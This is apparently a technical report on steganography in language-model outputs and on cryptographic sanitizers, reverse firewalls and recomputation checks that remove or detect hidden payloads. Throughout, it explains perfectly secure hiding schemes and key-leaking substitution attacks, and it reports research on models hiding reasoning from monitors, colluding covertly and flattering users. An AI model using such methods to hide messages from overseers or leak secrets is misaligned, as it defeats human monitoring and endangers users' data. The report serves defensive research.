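# Removing hidden information from untrusted AI outputs: what cryptographic reverse firewalls can and cannot do

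## The problem of hidden information in a model's output

Steganography is the practice of hiding one message inside another, so that an onlooker sees only an ordinary letter, picture or file. Text from a large language model can hide information this way because nearly every sentence could be worded slightly differently, and the choice of wording can carry information nobody asked for. Someone who has to use a model they don't trust would want to remove any hidden information and keep the answer.

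Since the 1990s, cryptographers have worked on a closely related problem, in which someone tampers with encryption software so that it still encrypts correctly but leaks its keys through numbers that look random. One of their remedies is the cryptographic reverse firewall, an intermediary that replaces the random part of each outgoing message with fresh randomness of its own. Cryptographers have proved that this works for encrypted messages, and they have also proved limits on when it does. English prose is harder to work with, and it is not obvious how much of the remedy carries over.

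### Four parties

Suppose a firm uses a language model to answer customers' email, and the model can see account records, including someone's four-digit PIN. The *untrusted model* holds this secret and writes the reply. A *trusted layer*, which could be a short program, a weaker model or a clerk, can change the reply before it is sent. The *legitimate user* is the customer who wrote in and needs a correct, readable answer. A *hidden recipient* also sees the reply and wants the PIN.

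The visible reply is called the cover, and the message hidden in it is the payload. A covert channel is any feature of permitted communication that can carry a payload its designers did not intend. A sanitizer is a trusted layer that alters the output to remove payloads while keeping it useful. This setup comes from the "prisoners' problem" of 1984, in which two inmates plan an escape through letters that a warden reads.

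The hidden recipient may be a person. *TrojanStego* (2025) describes an attacker who tampers with a model and publishes it as a tool for summarising documents or answering email. An honest user downloads it and runs it on internal mail. The attacker can then recover the hidden information by reading the replies, or a company report written with the model's help, without access to the user's computer or prompts.

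The recipient of hidden information may also be another AI system. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, consider groups of AI agents that exchange messages while an overseer reads them. They argue that such agents might hide messages even without a wish to deceive. Suppose training rewards an agent for its main goal and adds a second term that drops if the overseer catches it colluding. If coordination helps with the main goal, and only visible coordination lowers the second term, then hidden coordination earns the highest total reward. An agent trained this way has an incentive to hide messages, but it may not have the skill to do so.

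A model can also hide information for its own later use. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers read that reasoning to check on them. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to hide an intermediate result in innocent-looking text and use it later in the same answer. The hidden result was one of 18 election years, so it carried at most 4.2 bits, and the model learned to use it accurately in four of six training runs. On average, the hidden step made the answers better at flattering the user's political views. A model could also hide information in notes that one run leaves for the next.

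### One sentence, one bit

Suppose the model and the hidden recipient share a code in which "starts" means 0 and "begins" means 1. When a customer asks when tomorrow's call is, the model can send the recipient one bit by choosing between "The call starts at nine" and "The call begins at nine". The customer learns the time either way. Fourteen such choices have 16,384 combinations, more than the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs, so an email of a few paragraphs could easily hold the whole PIN.

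A trusted layer can remove a message hidden in the choice between interchangeable words, such as "starts" and "begins", by making each choice again at random. The text remains just as useful to the customer, but the intended recipient of the hidden message sees only random choices. The layer doesn't need to know the code, or even whether there is one.

Rewording does not remove the hidden bit if the example changes slightly. Suppose the customer asks for any free time tomorrow, nine and ten are both free, and the model offers nine to send a 0 and ten to send a 1. However the layer rewords the reply, the bit remains, because the choice of time carries it. To remove the bit, the layer would have to look at the calendar and choose a time itself.

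Hidden information is a different problem from openly harmful content. A filter that understands the text can flag a reply that prints the PIN or gives dangerous instructions, but it can't detect a hidden payload this way because the text's visible meaning is harmless. A sanitizer does little about open harm, since replacing words with synonyms leaves dangerous instructions intact.

Unlike the toy example, a model can leak information without using a deliberate code. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models never to reveal a secret number, then gave them ordinary, unrelated tasks. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret. But a decoder trained on each model's response patterns still recovered two-digit secrets every time from the replies of two models, and four-digit secrets 82% of the time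 from Claude Opus 4.6. For secrets of four digits or more, the decoder did no better than chance on two of the eight models.

Fairoze and colleagues propose suppression as the explanation. A model avoids the value it has to protect, and the absence of that value reveals it. This fits an awkward result. When they replaced a short confidentiality instruction to Claude Opus 4.6 with a long and careful one, the decoder's accuracy per digit rose from 5% to 64%, where guessing would get 10%. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports a similar case in stories that models wrote under instructions not to reveal a secret word. The word never appeared, but a model told to hide "patience" wrote about a furious day trader demolishing furniture.

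So a sanitizer cannot count on finding a scheme, or on the model having one. The recipient may do all the work.

### Detecting and removing

Detecting a payload means deciding whether a particular text contains one. The classical method compares the text with a known distribution of innocent texts and looks for deviations. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that this is circular for a language model's reasoning, because assembling a sample of innocent texts already requires knowing which ones are innocent. Odd wording is also an unreliable sign, because it can be a harmless by-product of training, and a well-hidden payload looks normal.

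Their alternative is to compare how well readers perform a task after reading the text. If the suspected recipient does better than a trusted reader of similar ability, the text probably contains something that only the recipient can use. This seems promising when the recipient is the model itself, because a developer can run the comparison. It doesn't work when the recipient is a stranger who reads the firm's email, because nobody can observe how the stranger performs.

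The firm can remove hidden information without deciding which replies contain it, because the coin flip treats every reply the same way. The drawbacks are that it also alters replies that hide nothing, and that it doesn't tell the firm whether its model is leaking.

### Measuring what gets through

*Entropy* measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. For a random choice X whose outcomes have probabilities p(x), it is

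H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A choice between two equally likely synonyms has 1 bit of entropy, a choice that goes one way 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits, or 3.32 per digit. Text that could only have come out one way has zero entropy, so it cannot carry a hidden payload.

In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put one of four PINs, or none, into the instructions of the small open model Qwen3-8B and asked it for ten random even numbers below 10,000. From a single list, an observer with a copy of the model identified which of the five conditions had produced it 77.2% of the time. When the researchers asked for integers between 1 and 10 instead, the lists were nearly identical whatever the PIN, and the observer's accuracy fell to 20%, the same as guessing.

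*Mutual information* measures how much of the payload arrives. If M is the payload and M̂ the recipient's reading of it, then

I(M; M̂) = H(M) − H(M | M̂),

the uncertainty before reading minus the uncertainty left afterwards. Motwani and colleagues build it into their definition of steganography, which requires I(M; M̂) to be above zero. In experiments it is often easier to count how often a payload of n bits arrives intact. If that happens with frequency f, Roger and Greenblatt estimate the capacity as

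C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

The *residual capacity* is the number of payload bits per message that can still get through after sanitizing. For a one-bit payload that arrives correctly nine times in ten, the formula gives 0.53 bits. For the coin-flipping layer, where f is one half, it gives zero. With longer payloads the formula underestimates the capacity, because it treats a message with one wrong bit as if all of it had been lost.

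For these purposes, a *language model* is a randomized algorithm. *Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* (2024) gives a standard definition, in which a deterministic procedure takes the prompt and the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A sampling step then picks one token, and the process repeats. After "The call", the probabilities might be 0.6 for "starts", 0.3 for "begins" and 0.1 for "opens". That choice has about 1.3 bits of entropy, so two hundred choices like it would have about 260 bits, enough to encode nineteen four-digit PINs.

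A payload can enter at either stage. A tampered model can deliberately choose a token where an honest one would draw at random, or a secret in the context can shift the probabilities themselves, as happened with the PINs. If the replies had exactly the same distribution whatever the secret was, they would carry no information about it.

Requiring two sources of text, such as an honest model and a tampered one, to be exactly the same is usually too strict. Cryptographers settle for *computational indistinguishability*, which limits how well any efficient test can tell the sources apart. A test looks at a sample and answers yes or no, and its advantage is the difference between how often it answers yes for each source. In one experiment by Fairoze and colleagues, an AI judge that read replies for their meaning reported a private fact about the user in 8.2% of the cases where the fact was true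 and 2.4% of the cases where it was not, an advantage of 0.058. Their trained decoder had an advantage of 0.319.

Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has only a *negligible* advantage, one that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the security parameter (roughly, the key length) grows. At 128 bits, a typical target is 2⁻¹²⁸, about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The target is so small because small advantages add up over many messages. A test with an advantage of 0.001 is useless on one message but fairly informative after a million. Bhardwaj and colleagues needed only about twenty lists per PIN to recover 24 of 50 PINs exactly, even after discarding every list that contained the PIN or a near copy.

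Mutual information and indistinguishability can lead to different conclusions about whether an output contains hidden information. An encrypted payload may carry its full content in the sense of mutual information while looking like noise to any efficient algorithm without the key. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) applies this idea to watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify text as machine-made. If the text has enough entropy, no efficient algorithm without the detection key can tell marked text from unmarked. Watermarks are benign, but the same mathematics applies to harmful payloads. A trusted layer without the key cannot detect such a payload by reading the text, so any defense would have to alter the text.

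### An open question with a funder

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. In the project's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, the institute asks for theoretical bounds on what a system can encode in natural language and on existing mitigations such as paraphrasing and monitoring. It also says it is unclear whether training could ever produce the strongest known hiding methods, because they usually take much deeper computation than a language model performs internally. However, a person could still build such a method into the software around the model, and some leaks need no hiding method.

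Overseeing AI systems by reading what they write is also getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

Anyone who proposes a sanitizer should therefore state how many bits remain, against which adversary, and how much usefulness is lost. A pilot experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues gives partial answers. They added random noise to Qwen3-8B's scores for number tokens while it wrote its lists. Their strong adversary, which had the model's weights, the prompt template and the noise level, recovered four of six PINs without noise and none with the heaviest noise. That noise also raised perplexity, a measure of how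 badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 8.30 to 10.27. Six PINs is a very small sample, and the noisy runs used lower numerical precision than the clean ones. The experiment also did not measure how many bits leaked. For example, an adversary who narrows 10,000 candidates down to 100 has learned 6.6 of a PIN's 13.3 bits without recovering it.

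## Wardens that read, alter or forge messages

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, posed the prisoners' problem in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984). Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but every letter passes through the warden, who will put them both in solitary confinement if he finds anything encrypted. So they have to hide the plan inside letters that look ordinary. Researchers usually assume that the warden knows their method and lacks only a secret key, which they agreed on before their arrest.

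Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) explain in *On The Limits of Steganography* that Simmons told the story to get academics to think about a problem that was then classified, the verification of nuclear arms treaties. The US and the USSR wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor might report how many missiles were there, but it was not supposed to reveal where they were. Like the firm with its email model, the host country had to let an untrusted device send useful messages.

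A *passive warden* may only read the letters and raise the alarm. An *active warden* may also change them before passing them on. A *malicious warden* may write his own letters and pretend that they came from Alice. Anderson and Petitcolas give historical examples of the last two. A twentieth-century censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" In 1586 the English secret police forged a postscript to a letter from Mary Queen of Scots, asking the chief conspirator for the names of the six men who were to assassinate Elizabeth I. The police had to break Mary's cipher to do this, whereas the censor could change the telegram without knowing any code it might contain.

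Simmons's own warden is malicious. He allows the letters because he hopes to deceive one of the prisoners, as Seberry recounts in *A Subliminal Channel in Codes for Authentication Without Secrecy*. Alice and Bob therefore add authentication bits, which prove who wrote a letter. Simmons showed that these bits create a covert channel. He explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that if a letter has r bits of authentication, the prisoners can use a smaller number, l, for a hidden message, leaving r − l bits of protection against forgery. With 40 bits of authentication and 20 hidden bits, a forger's chance of success rises from about one in a trillion to about one in a million. The prisoners may well accept that risk, and the hidden message doesn't change the visible letter.

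### A warden who only reads

A passive warden has to decide whether a letter came from an innocent Alice or a plotting one. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats this as a statistical test between two distributions. Innocent letters have the distribution P_C and letters with a payload have the distribution P_S. The relative entropy between them is

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(c) log₂ [P_C(c) / P_S(c)],

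where the sum runs over all possible letters c. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cachin calls a hiding method ε-secure if the relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. A warden who never accuses an innocent writer will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε). But small differences add up. Over n independent letters, the best test's chance of missing the plot shrinks roughly like 2^(−nε), so a method with any positive relative entropy gives Alice away if she writes for long enough.

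Suppose a language model continues "The call" with "starts" 60% of the time, "begins" 30% and "opens" 10%. Alice encrypts her message, so that its bits look like coin flips, and hides one bit per sentence by writing "starts" for 0 and one of the other two words for 1. She therefore uses "starts" only half the time, which gives a relative entropy of 0.029 bits per sentence. The warden can learn almost nothing from one sentence, but over 200 sentences an innocent writer would use "starts" about 120 times and Alice about 100 times, a gap of nearly three standard deviations.

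Alice can close this gap completely. For a 0 she always writes "starts". For a 1 she writes "starts" with probability 1/5, "begins" with probability 3/5 and "opens" with probability 1/5. This gives the following joint probabilities.

| Encrypted bit | "starts" | "begins" | "opens" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

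The bottom row matches the innocent model exactly. If Bob sees "begins" or "opens", he knows the bit was 1. If he sees "starts", the odds are five to one that it was 0. He learns 0.61 bits per sentence on average, and with some redundancy he can recover the whole message.

A table like this, whose row and column totals are fixed in advance, is a *coupling* of the two distributions. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, proved that a way of encoding encrypted bits is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. They also worked out which coupling carries the most information. If X is the encrypted message and S the text that Alice sends, then

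I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S).

Perfect security fixes the first two terms, so Bob learns the most when the joint entropy H(X, S) is as low as possible. The table above shows the minimum entropy coupling for its example. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general, but fast approximations come within one bit of it.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested an iterative version of the method on text from GPT-2 and on speech and image generators. The relative entropy they measured was about the size of the computer's rounding errors. Three earlier methods left differences many orders of magnitude larger and generally carried less information per step. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that the method makes some bit errors and that computing the couplings is slow when the model's vocabulary is large. These drawbacks make the method less practical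 for Alice and Bob but don't help the warden detect hidden messages.

If the cover distribution is unchanged, no statistical test or human reader can do better than guessing from the text alone. Knowing that distribution used to be the hard part, because nobody knows the exact distribution of human letters. Cachin points out that a string of random bits encrypted with a one-time pad is perfectly secure under his definition if innocent prisoners also send each other random bits, but no real warden would let such a letter through. With a language model, whoever controls the sampling step can get the exact innocent distribution from the model.

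*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) gives a version for senders who don't know the distribution and can only draw samples from it. Its passive warden may look at as many innocent messages as he likes. He then gets access to a source that is either the ordinary channel or Alice's encoder. He may choose the hidden messages himself, and he has to say which source it is. The encoder draws samples until a keyed function gives the required bit, and a warden with limited computing power has only a negligible advantage over guessing. The scheme requires that no single block of text has a probability of one half or more. A sentence with "starts" at 60% fails this condition, but a block of two such sentences meets it.

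The proof depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Hopper and colleagues also argue that secure steganography requires one-way functions, so it exists if and only if they do. A general method for detecting hidden messages would therefore rule out one-way functions and break most of modern cryptography, since ordinary encryption needs them too.

The proof makes a more questionable assumption, that Alice can draw independent samples and rewind the channel to an earlier point. Hopper and colleagues acknowledge that a human writer may not be able to do this and that a real warden would exploit that limitation. The assumption is harmless for a language model, because software can return to any point in the text and sample again.

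### A warden who alters

An active warden that alters every message can stop far more hidden messages than one that alters only suspicious ones. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *StegoGuard-LM*, hid messages in the synonym choices of replies from two small open models. Rewriting every reply prevented full recovery of 103 of 104 messages. Rewriting only the replies that a detector flagged, with the detector set to limit false alarms, stopped one. A more sensitive setting gave better protection but led to changes in 35 of 104 clean replies. The hiding method was not perfectly secure, and a perfectly secure one would be harder to detect.

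The warden's changes have to leave the message usable. Without that limit, he can win easily. Hopper and colleagues note that he could replace each message with a new random draw from the channel, which destroys any payload. But then Bob no longer receives what Alice wrote, and the firm's customer gets a plausible email about somebody else's appointment.

*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) calls the right amount of damage *minimal requisite fidelity*. Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose RADIANT team developed such wardens, describes it as a level of fidelity that is acceptable to users but too low for covert communication to survive. To find that level, the warden needs to know which parts of the data users rely on.

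Internet packets are a good example because published rules give each part of the header a meaning. In version 4 of the Internet Protocol, the header contains a 16-bit identification field, which helps the receiver reassemble a packet if a router has split it into fragments. Suppose a tampered computer sends a whole packet, marks it "don't fragment", and writes the PIN 4821 in that field. The receiver doesn't need the field for reassembly, and 16 bits are more than enough for a four-digit PIN.

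The warden first checks that the packet is whole and that its flag forbids splitting. He then overwrites the identification number with zero and recalculates the header's checksum, a short number that routers use to catch transmission errors. The packet arrives as before, and the field now has a residual capacity of zero. He cannot zero the number in fragments, because the receiver needs a shared number to match them, so he has to pick a new number for each group and remember it.

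Other fields need more care. Each router lowers the time-to-live field by one and discards the packet when the field reaches zero, so a random value could keep the packet from arriving. The warden can instead set the field to the same sufficiently large value in every packet. He can't change the destination address, because the packet would go to the wrong place. The sender can still leak information by choosing whom to contact, or when.

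Fisk and colleagues promise, with high assurance, the complete removal of certain channels in *structured* carriers such as packet headers. For *unstructured* carriers, such as pictures, the limit on removal is human perception. Prose is unstructured too, because no specification lists which differences in wording a reader may ignore. Even in networks, covert channels can automatically adjust to get past new filters, as *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes.

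Anderson and Petitcolas attacked hidden copyright marks in sound recordings by deleting a few samples at random and duplicating a similar number. With this simple method, they could delete or duplicate one sample in 500 in classical music before they or their colleagues heard any difference, but only one in 8,000 in a pure tone. With better resampling, they managed one in 50 for speech. The small shifts in timing were enough to disrupt a typical marking scheme, because its reader looked for the mark at exact positions.

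A hider who expects this attack can choose a more robust mark, so a warden who defeats existing schemes still doesn't know how much hidden information the best possible scheme could get through.

### Capacity when both sides have a budget

Moulin and O'Sullivan (2003), in *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding*, answer that question with a game. The hider inserts a payload into an original work, distorting it by at most D₁. The attacker, an active warden in this report's terms, then distorts the result by at most D₂. The hider tries to maximize the number of bits that arrive, and the attacker tries to minimize it. The *hiding capacity* is the value of this game when both play optimally.

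Cohen and Lapidoth (2002), in *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, give an exact formula for one case. The original is a long sequence of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance σ². Distortion is the average squared change per number, and both sides must stay within their limits every time, with probability one. The hider and the recipient share a secret key. The attacker knows the hiding method but not the key, and the recipient doesn't know the attack. Capacity means the highest rate, in bits per number, at which the chance of a decoding error tends to zero as the sequence grows. It is

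C = max over A of ½ log₂(1 + s(A)),

where

s(A) = [D₁ − (A − σ² − D₁)² / (4σ²)] · (1/D₂ − 1/A).

Here A is the mean square of the numbers after the hider embeds the payload. The hider can choose any A between (σ − √D₁)² and (σ + √D₁)² that is at least D₂. If D₂ is so large that no such A exists, the capacity is zero.

Suppose the original numbers have a standard deviation of 10, so σ² = 100, and the hider may change them by a mean square of 1. In the first case, the warden may change the result by the same mean square, so D₂ = 1. The best A is then about 101, s(A) is 0.990, and the capacity is 0.496 bits per number. A file of a million numbers could carry about 496,000 hidden bits, enough for about 37,000 four-digit PINs.

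If the warden is allowed 25 times as much distortion (D₂ = 25), his typical change is 5, which is five times the hider's and half the standard deviation of the original. A picture changed that much would look ugly. But the best A is now about 101.6 and s(A) is 0.0301, so the capacity is still 0.021 bits per number, or about 21,000 bits in the same file.

In this example the capacity reaches zero only when D₂ is 121 or more, which is large enough for the warden to set every number to zero and deliver an empty file.

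The recipient gains no capacity from having the original for comparison, so keeping the original secret doesn't help the warden. Cohen and Lapidoth show that adding independent noise is a weaker attack than the best one, which takes the whole received sequence into account. With D₂ = 25, the best additive attack would leave 0.028 bits per number, about a third more than the best attack overall.

If the budgets only have to hold on average, the capacity is zero. The warden with D₂ = 1 can, for example, erase one file in 121, chosen at random, and leave the others alone. His average distortion stays within 1, but the chance of a decoding error can never fall below about 1 in 121, and the definition of capacity requires it to tend to zero. The other 120 files still deliver their payloads in full, so a capacity of zero in this sense offers little protection against stolen PINs.

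Real files may hold less than the formula suggests. Cohen and Lapidoth prove that the independent Gaussian source has the highest capacity among a broad class of sources with the same mean square. *The Edge Process Model and Its Application to Information-Hiding Capacity Analysis* (Voloshynovskiy, Koval and colleagues, 2006) uses a more detailed statistical model of images, which treats edges separately from flat regions, and estimates significantly lower capacities for real pictures. Text has no obvious counterpart to squared distance; changing "nine" to "ten", for example, alters only a few letters but makes the customer miss the call.

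### What survives an active warden

The game assumes that hider and recipient share a key. Hopper and colleagues prove that such a key lets hidden messages survive any active warden whose changes are suitably limited. Suppose Alice and Bob share two secret sample letters, one meaning 0 and the other 1. Alice sends one, the warden alters it, and Bob checks which sample it still resembles. The warden has never seen the other sample, so he can't deliberately make the letter look like it. If an unrelated sample would pass Bob's check at most a quarter of the time, five repetitions bring the error below one in a thousand per bit. Hopper and colleagues concede that their scheme looks impractical, but it shows that no warden with this kind of limit can be sure of removing every hidden message.

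The warden does much better when the sender and receiver share no key. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, show that the number of errors he needs to disrupt an unkeyed channel grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. If the cover becomes a hundred times longer, he needs at most about ten times as many errors. Surprisingly, then, spreading a message over a longer cover makes it more fragile.

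Anderson and Petitcolas concluded that an active warden can close the hidden channel if he understands the communication as well as Alice and Bob do and its content separates cleanly from the parts that could have been different. He can do this by replacing those parts with noise. The identification number in an unfragmented packet, for example, separates cleanly from the packet's content. In many pictures and recordings, the content and the replaceable parts are mixed together, and Alice can use a key to choose where to put her marks. The warden then has to add his own marks without knowing where hers are, which reduces the channel's capacity but doesn't eliminate it.

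In an example from Anderson and Petitcolas, Alice uses a key to group the bits of her cover into blocks of k, and hides one bit in each block by making its number of ones odd or even. The warden may change one bit in k, but he doesn't know which bits belong together. For large k, he leaves about 1/e of the blocks, or 37%, untouched, so an error-correcting code can still get a message through. In this version Alice and Bob have no shared secret beforehand, so Alice must announce the key after the cover has arrived, by a route the warden can't block. Anderson and Petitcolas acknowledge that this is a weakness.

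In *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden*, Craver (1998) found a way to do without a shared secret by putting information openly in content the warden has to preserve. Anderson and Petitcolas illustrate the idea with a short story in which the places the characters visit, and the order of the visits, spell out the message. The warden can replace every adjective without removing the message, because removing it would mean changing the places and therefore the plot.

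## Free choice as a hidden channel, and how to remove it

The warden in the prisoners' problem struggles because nobody has written down which parts of a letter Alice was free to choose. Encryption software is easier to reason about because a published standard defines what the program has to compute and which values it may choose freely, usually random numbers. An attacker who has tampered with the program can hide information in those choices.

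In *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014) call replacing an honest program with a tampered one an *algorithm-substitution attack*. They wrote in response to the 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance, though they had no evidence that any agency had used such an attack.

### Two tests for a tampered program

An honest encryption program takes the user's key K and a message M and produces a ciphertext C. The tampered program takes the same inputs and a second key, K̃, which the attacker has built into the code. Its ciphertexts must still decrypt correctly with the ordinary decryption program, or users would soon notice. Bellare and colleagues call this requirement *decryptability*.

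They then define two tests. Both start with a coin flip that decides whether the honest or the tampered program is running. In the *detection* test, a user who knows K but not K̃ asks for encryptions of any messages and guesses which program produced them. In the *surveillance* test, the attacker, who knows K̃ but not K, does the same. Each player's advantage is

2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1,

which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for someone who is always right.

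The attacker's ideal program gives users an advantage near 0 and the attacker an advantage near 1. An encryption scheme is secure against surveillance if the attacker's advantage is small for every tampered program that satisfies decryptability. This requirement is strong because an attacker who can't tell whether the tampered program is running can't use its output to read anyone's messages.

### Leaking a key by choosing random numbers

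Many encryption methods mix in a fresh random number, so that encrypting "yes" twice gives two different ciphertexts. This number is often sent unencrypted alongside the encrypted message. In the first message, a tampered program can replace it with the user's key K, encrypted under the attacker's key. Well-encrypted data looks random, so even a user who knows K sees nothing wrong when examining the ciphertext. The attacker decrypts the number and gets K.

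A weakness of this version is that the same "random" number appears again if the user resets the device. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks on Symmetric Encryption* (Carnemolla and Di Raimondo, 2024) describes a stricter detection test in which the tester may reset the program and inspect its memory. This test detects the simple attack but can miss versions that save nothing between messages.

Hiding the random number doesn't solve the problem. In what Bellare and colleagues call the *biased-ciphertext attack*, the attacker and the tampered program share a keyed function that labels every possible ciphertext 0 or 1. For any message, about half of the valid ciphertexts have each label. The program picks at random from the half whose label matches the next bit of K. The recipient decrypts the message as usual, while the attacker computes the label and learns one bit. After 128 messages, the attacker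 has the full 128-bit key.

Users can't see the bias because they don't know which ciphertexts belong to which half, and a random pick from a secret random half looks like a random pick from the whole. If the honest program chooses among d random values, a user who sees q ciphertexts has an advantage of at most q/2ᵈ in detecting the bias, plus the advantage of an efficient test at telling the keyed function from a truly random one. Seven random bits give d = 128, which makes the first term q/2¹²⁸. Real schemes typically use 96 to 128 random bits.

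The steganographic encoder of Hopper, Langford and von Ahn works in much the same way, but uses letters instead of ciphertexts. Carnemolla and Di Raimondo report that later research proved that substitution attacks and steganography are equivalent.

A program can find a ciphertext with the right label by encrypting the message repeatedly with new random numbers. One bit takes two attempts on average. To leak k bits in one message, the program needs a function with k-bit labels. A random ciphertext then matches with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the search takes about 2ᵏ attempts. At a million encryptions per second, a four-digit PIN, which needs 14 bits or about 16,000 attempts, takes a sixtieth of a second. Forty bits would take nearly 13 days, and a whole 128-bit key is infeasible. A program that has to search will therefore leak a few bits in each of many messages. A program that can write its payload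 straight into a visible random number doesn't need to search.

### When only one ciphertext is valid

Bellare and colleagues say that a scheme has *unique ciphertexts* if, for each key and message M, only one ciphertext decrypts to M. They prove that the attacker's advantage in the surveillance test against such a scheme is exactly zero. Decryptability requires the tampered program to output a ciphertext that decrypts to M, and the only such ciphertext is the one the honest program outputs. The two programs therefore behave identically, so no amount of computing power helps the attacker.

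The proof of this works by counting valid ciphertexts. It can't rely on the usual guarantees of encryption, because they assume an adversary who doesn't know K, and the tampered program has K.

Even if the honest program uses no random numbers, a tampered version may still be able to leak information. Suppose a format ends each ciphertext with a byte that the honest program always sets to zero and the decryption program ignores. A tampered program could put eight bits of the key in that byte. To prevent this, the decryption program has to reject every ciphertext except the expected one.

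Without random numbers, two identical messages might produce identical ciphertexts, and an eavesdropper would learn that a message had been repeated. The sender and recipient can avoid this by each keeping a count of messages and including it in the computation, so that a repeated "yes" looks different each time. Bellare and colleagues show how to convert widely used methods, including GCM, into schemes of this kind without losing efficiency. The two counts have to match, so the approach suits a reliable connection better than one that loses messages.

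Bellare and colleagues call their general lesson "the danger of choice". For example, flexible standards often let a program decide how much padding to add to a message, and the length of the padding can then carry a payload. Their theorem covers only the ciphertext, so a tampered program could still leak the key through the timing of its messages or through random numbers elsewhere in the protocol. If a protocol needs random numbers, a reverse firewall can replace them in transit.

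### Secret triggers and stolen keys

The theorem assumes decryptability, meaning that every ciphertext decrypts correctly, and this assumption turned out to be fragile. Carnemolla and Di Raimondo describe an objection from 2015. Suppose a tampered program behaves correctly unless it receives one secret 128-bit trigger message, in which case it outputs the user's key. A user who tests a billion messages has a chance of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ of finding the trigger, but the attacker already knows the trigger and only has to get the user to encrypt it.

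The original definition excludes this program because one of its ciphertexts doesn't decrypt. But no realistic test would catch that failure, so a real attacker would have little reason to avoid it. If the definition allows even very rare decryption failures, the trigger works against every scheme, including those with unique ciphertexts, so no scheme counts as secure.

The critics propose looking for the leak after it has happened. The attacker first plays the surveillance test, and a detector then receives the user's key and a full record of the messages and ciphertexts. A scheme resists subversion if some detector has at least as large an advantage as the attacker, whatever the tampered program does. Schemes with unique ciphertexts meet this standard because the detector can encrypt each recorded message again with an honest program and compare the results. Any ciphertext that leaked information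 to the attacker must differ from the recomputed one. The attacker may still get the key, but the record will contain evidence of the leak.

Earlier results dealt separately with attackers who substitute the program and attackers who exfiltrate keys. Colombo and Vizár (2025), in *(Im)Possibility of Symmetric Encryption against Coordinated Algorithm Substitution Attacks and Key Exfiltration*, prove that no encryption scheme can by itself withstand both attacks combined. Their fix reintroduces random numbers but takes them from an outside source that others can verify, so the program cannot choose which number it uses.

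### Recomputing a language model's reply

A firm can check a language model's replies in a similar way, by recording them and computing them again, if it has a trusted copy of the model. In this case, unlike in the email example, the firm trusts the model but distrusts the server that runs it.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has taken over such a server and wants to steal the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced. The server has to send replies to customers, so the firm can't disconnect it. The attacker can hide pieces of the weights in those replies and collect them by posing as a customer.

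Models usually choose their tokens at random, which seems to rule out recomputation. But the server derives all its random numbers from a *seed*, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. In one common method, Gumbel-max sampling, the software uses the seed to generate a random offset for every possible token. It adds the offset to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the seed gives these offsets after "The call":

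| | "starts" | "begins" | "opens" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Logarithm of the probability | −0.511 | −1.204 | −2.303 |
| Offset from the seed | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| Total | −0.311 | −0.104 | −1.903 |

With the prompt, weights and seed fixed, an honest server writes "begins". If the reply contains "starts" instead, something has interfered with the choice, even though "starts" is the more likely word and no reader would find it odd. The one correct token corresponds to the unique ciphertext.

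Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed this comparison in *DiFR* to check whether a provider is running its model correctly. According to Rinberg and colleagues, the comparison can distinguish a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A mismatch may therefore indicate a bug, an undisclosed shortcut or theft.

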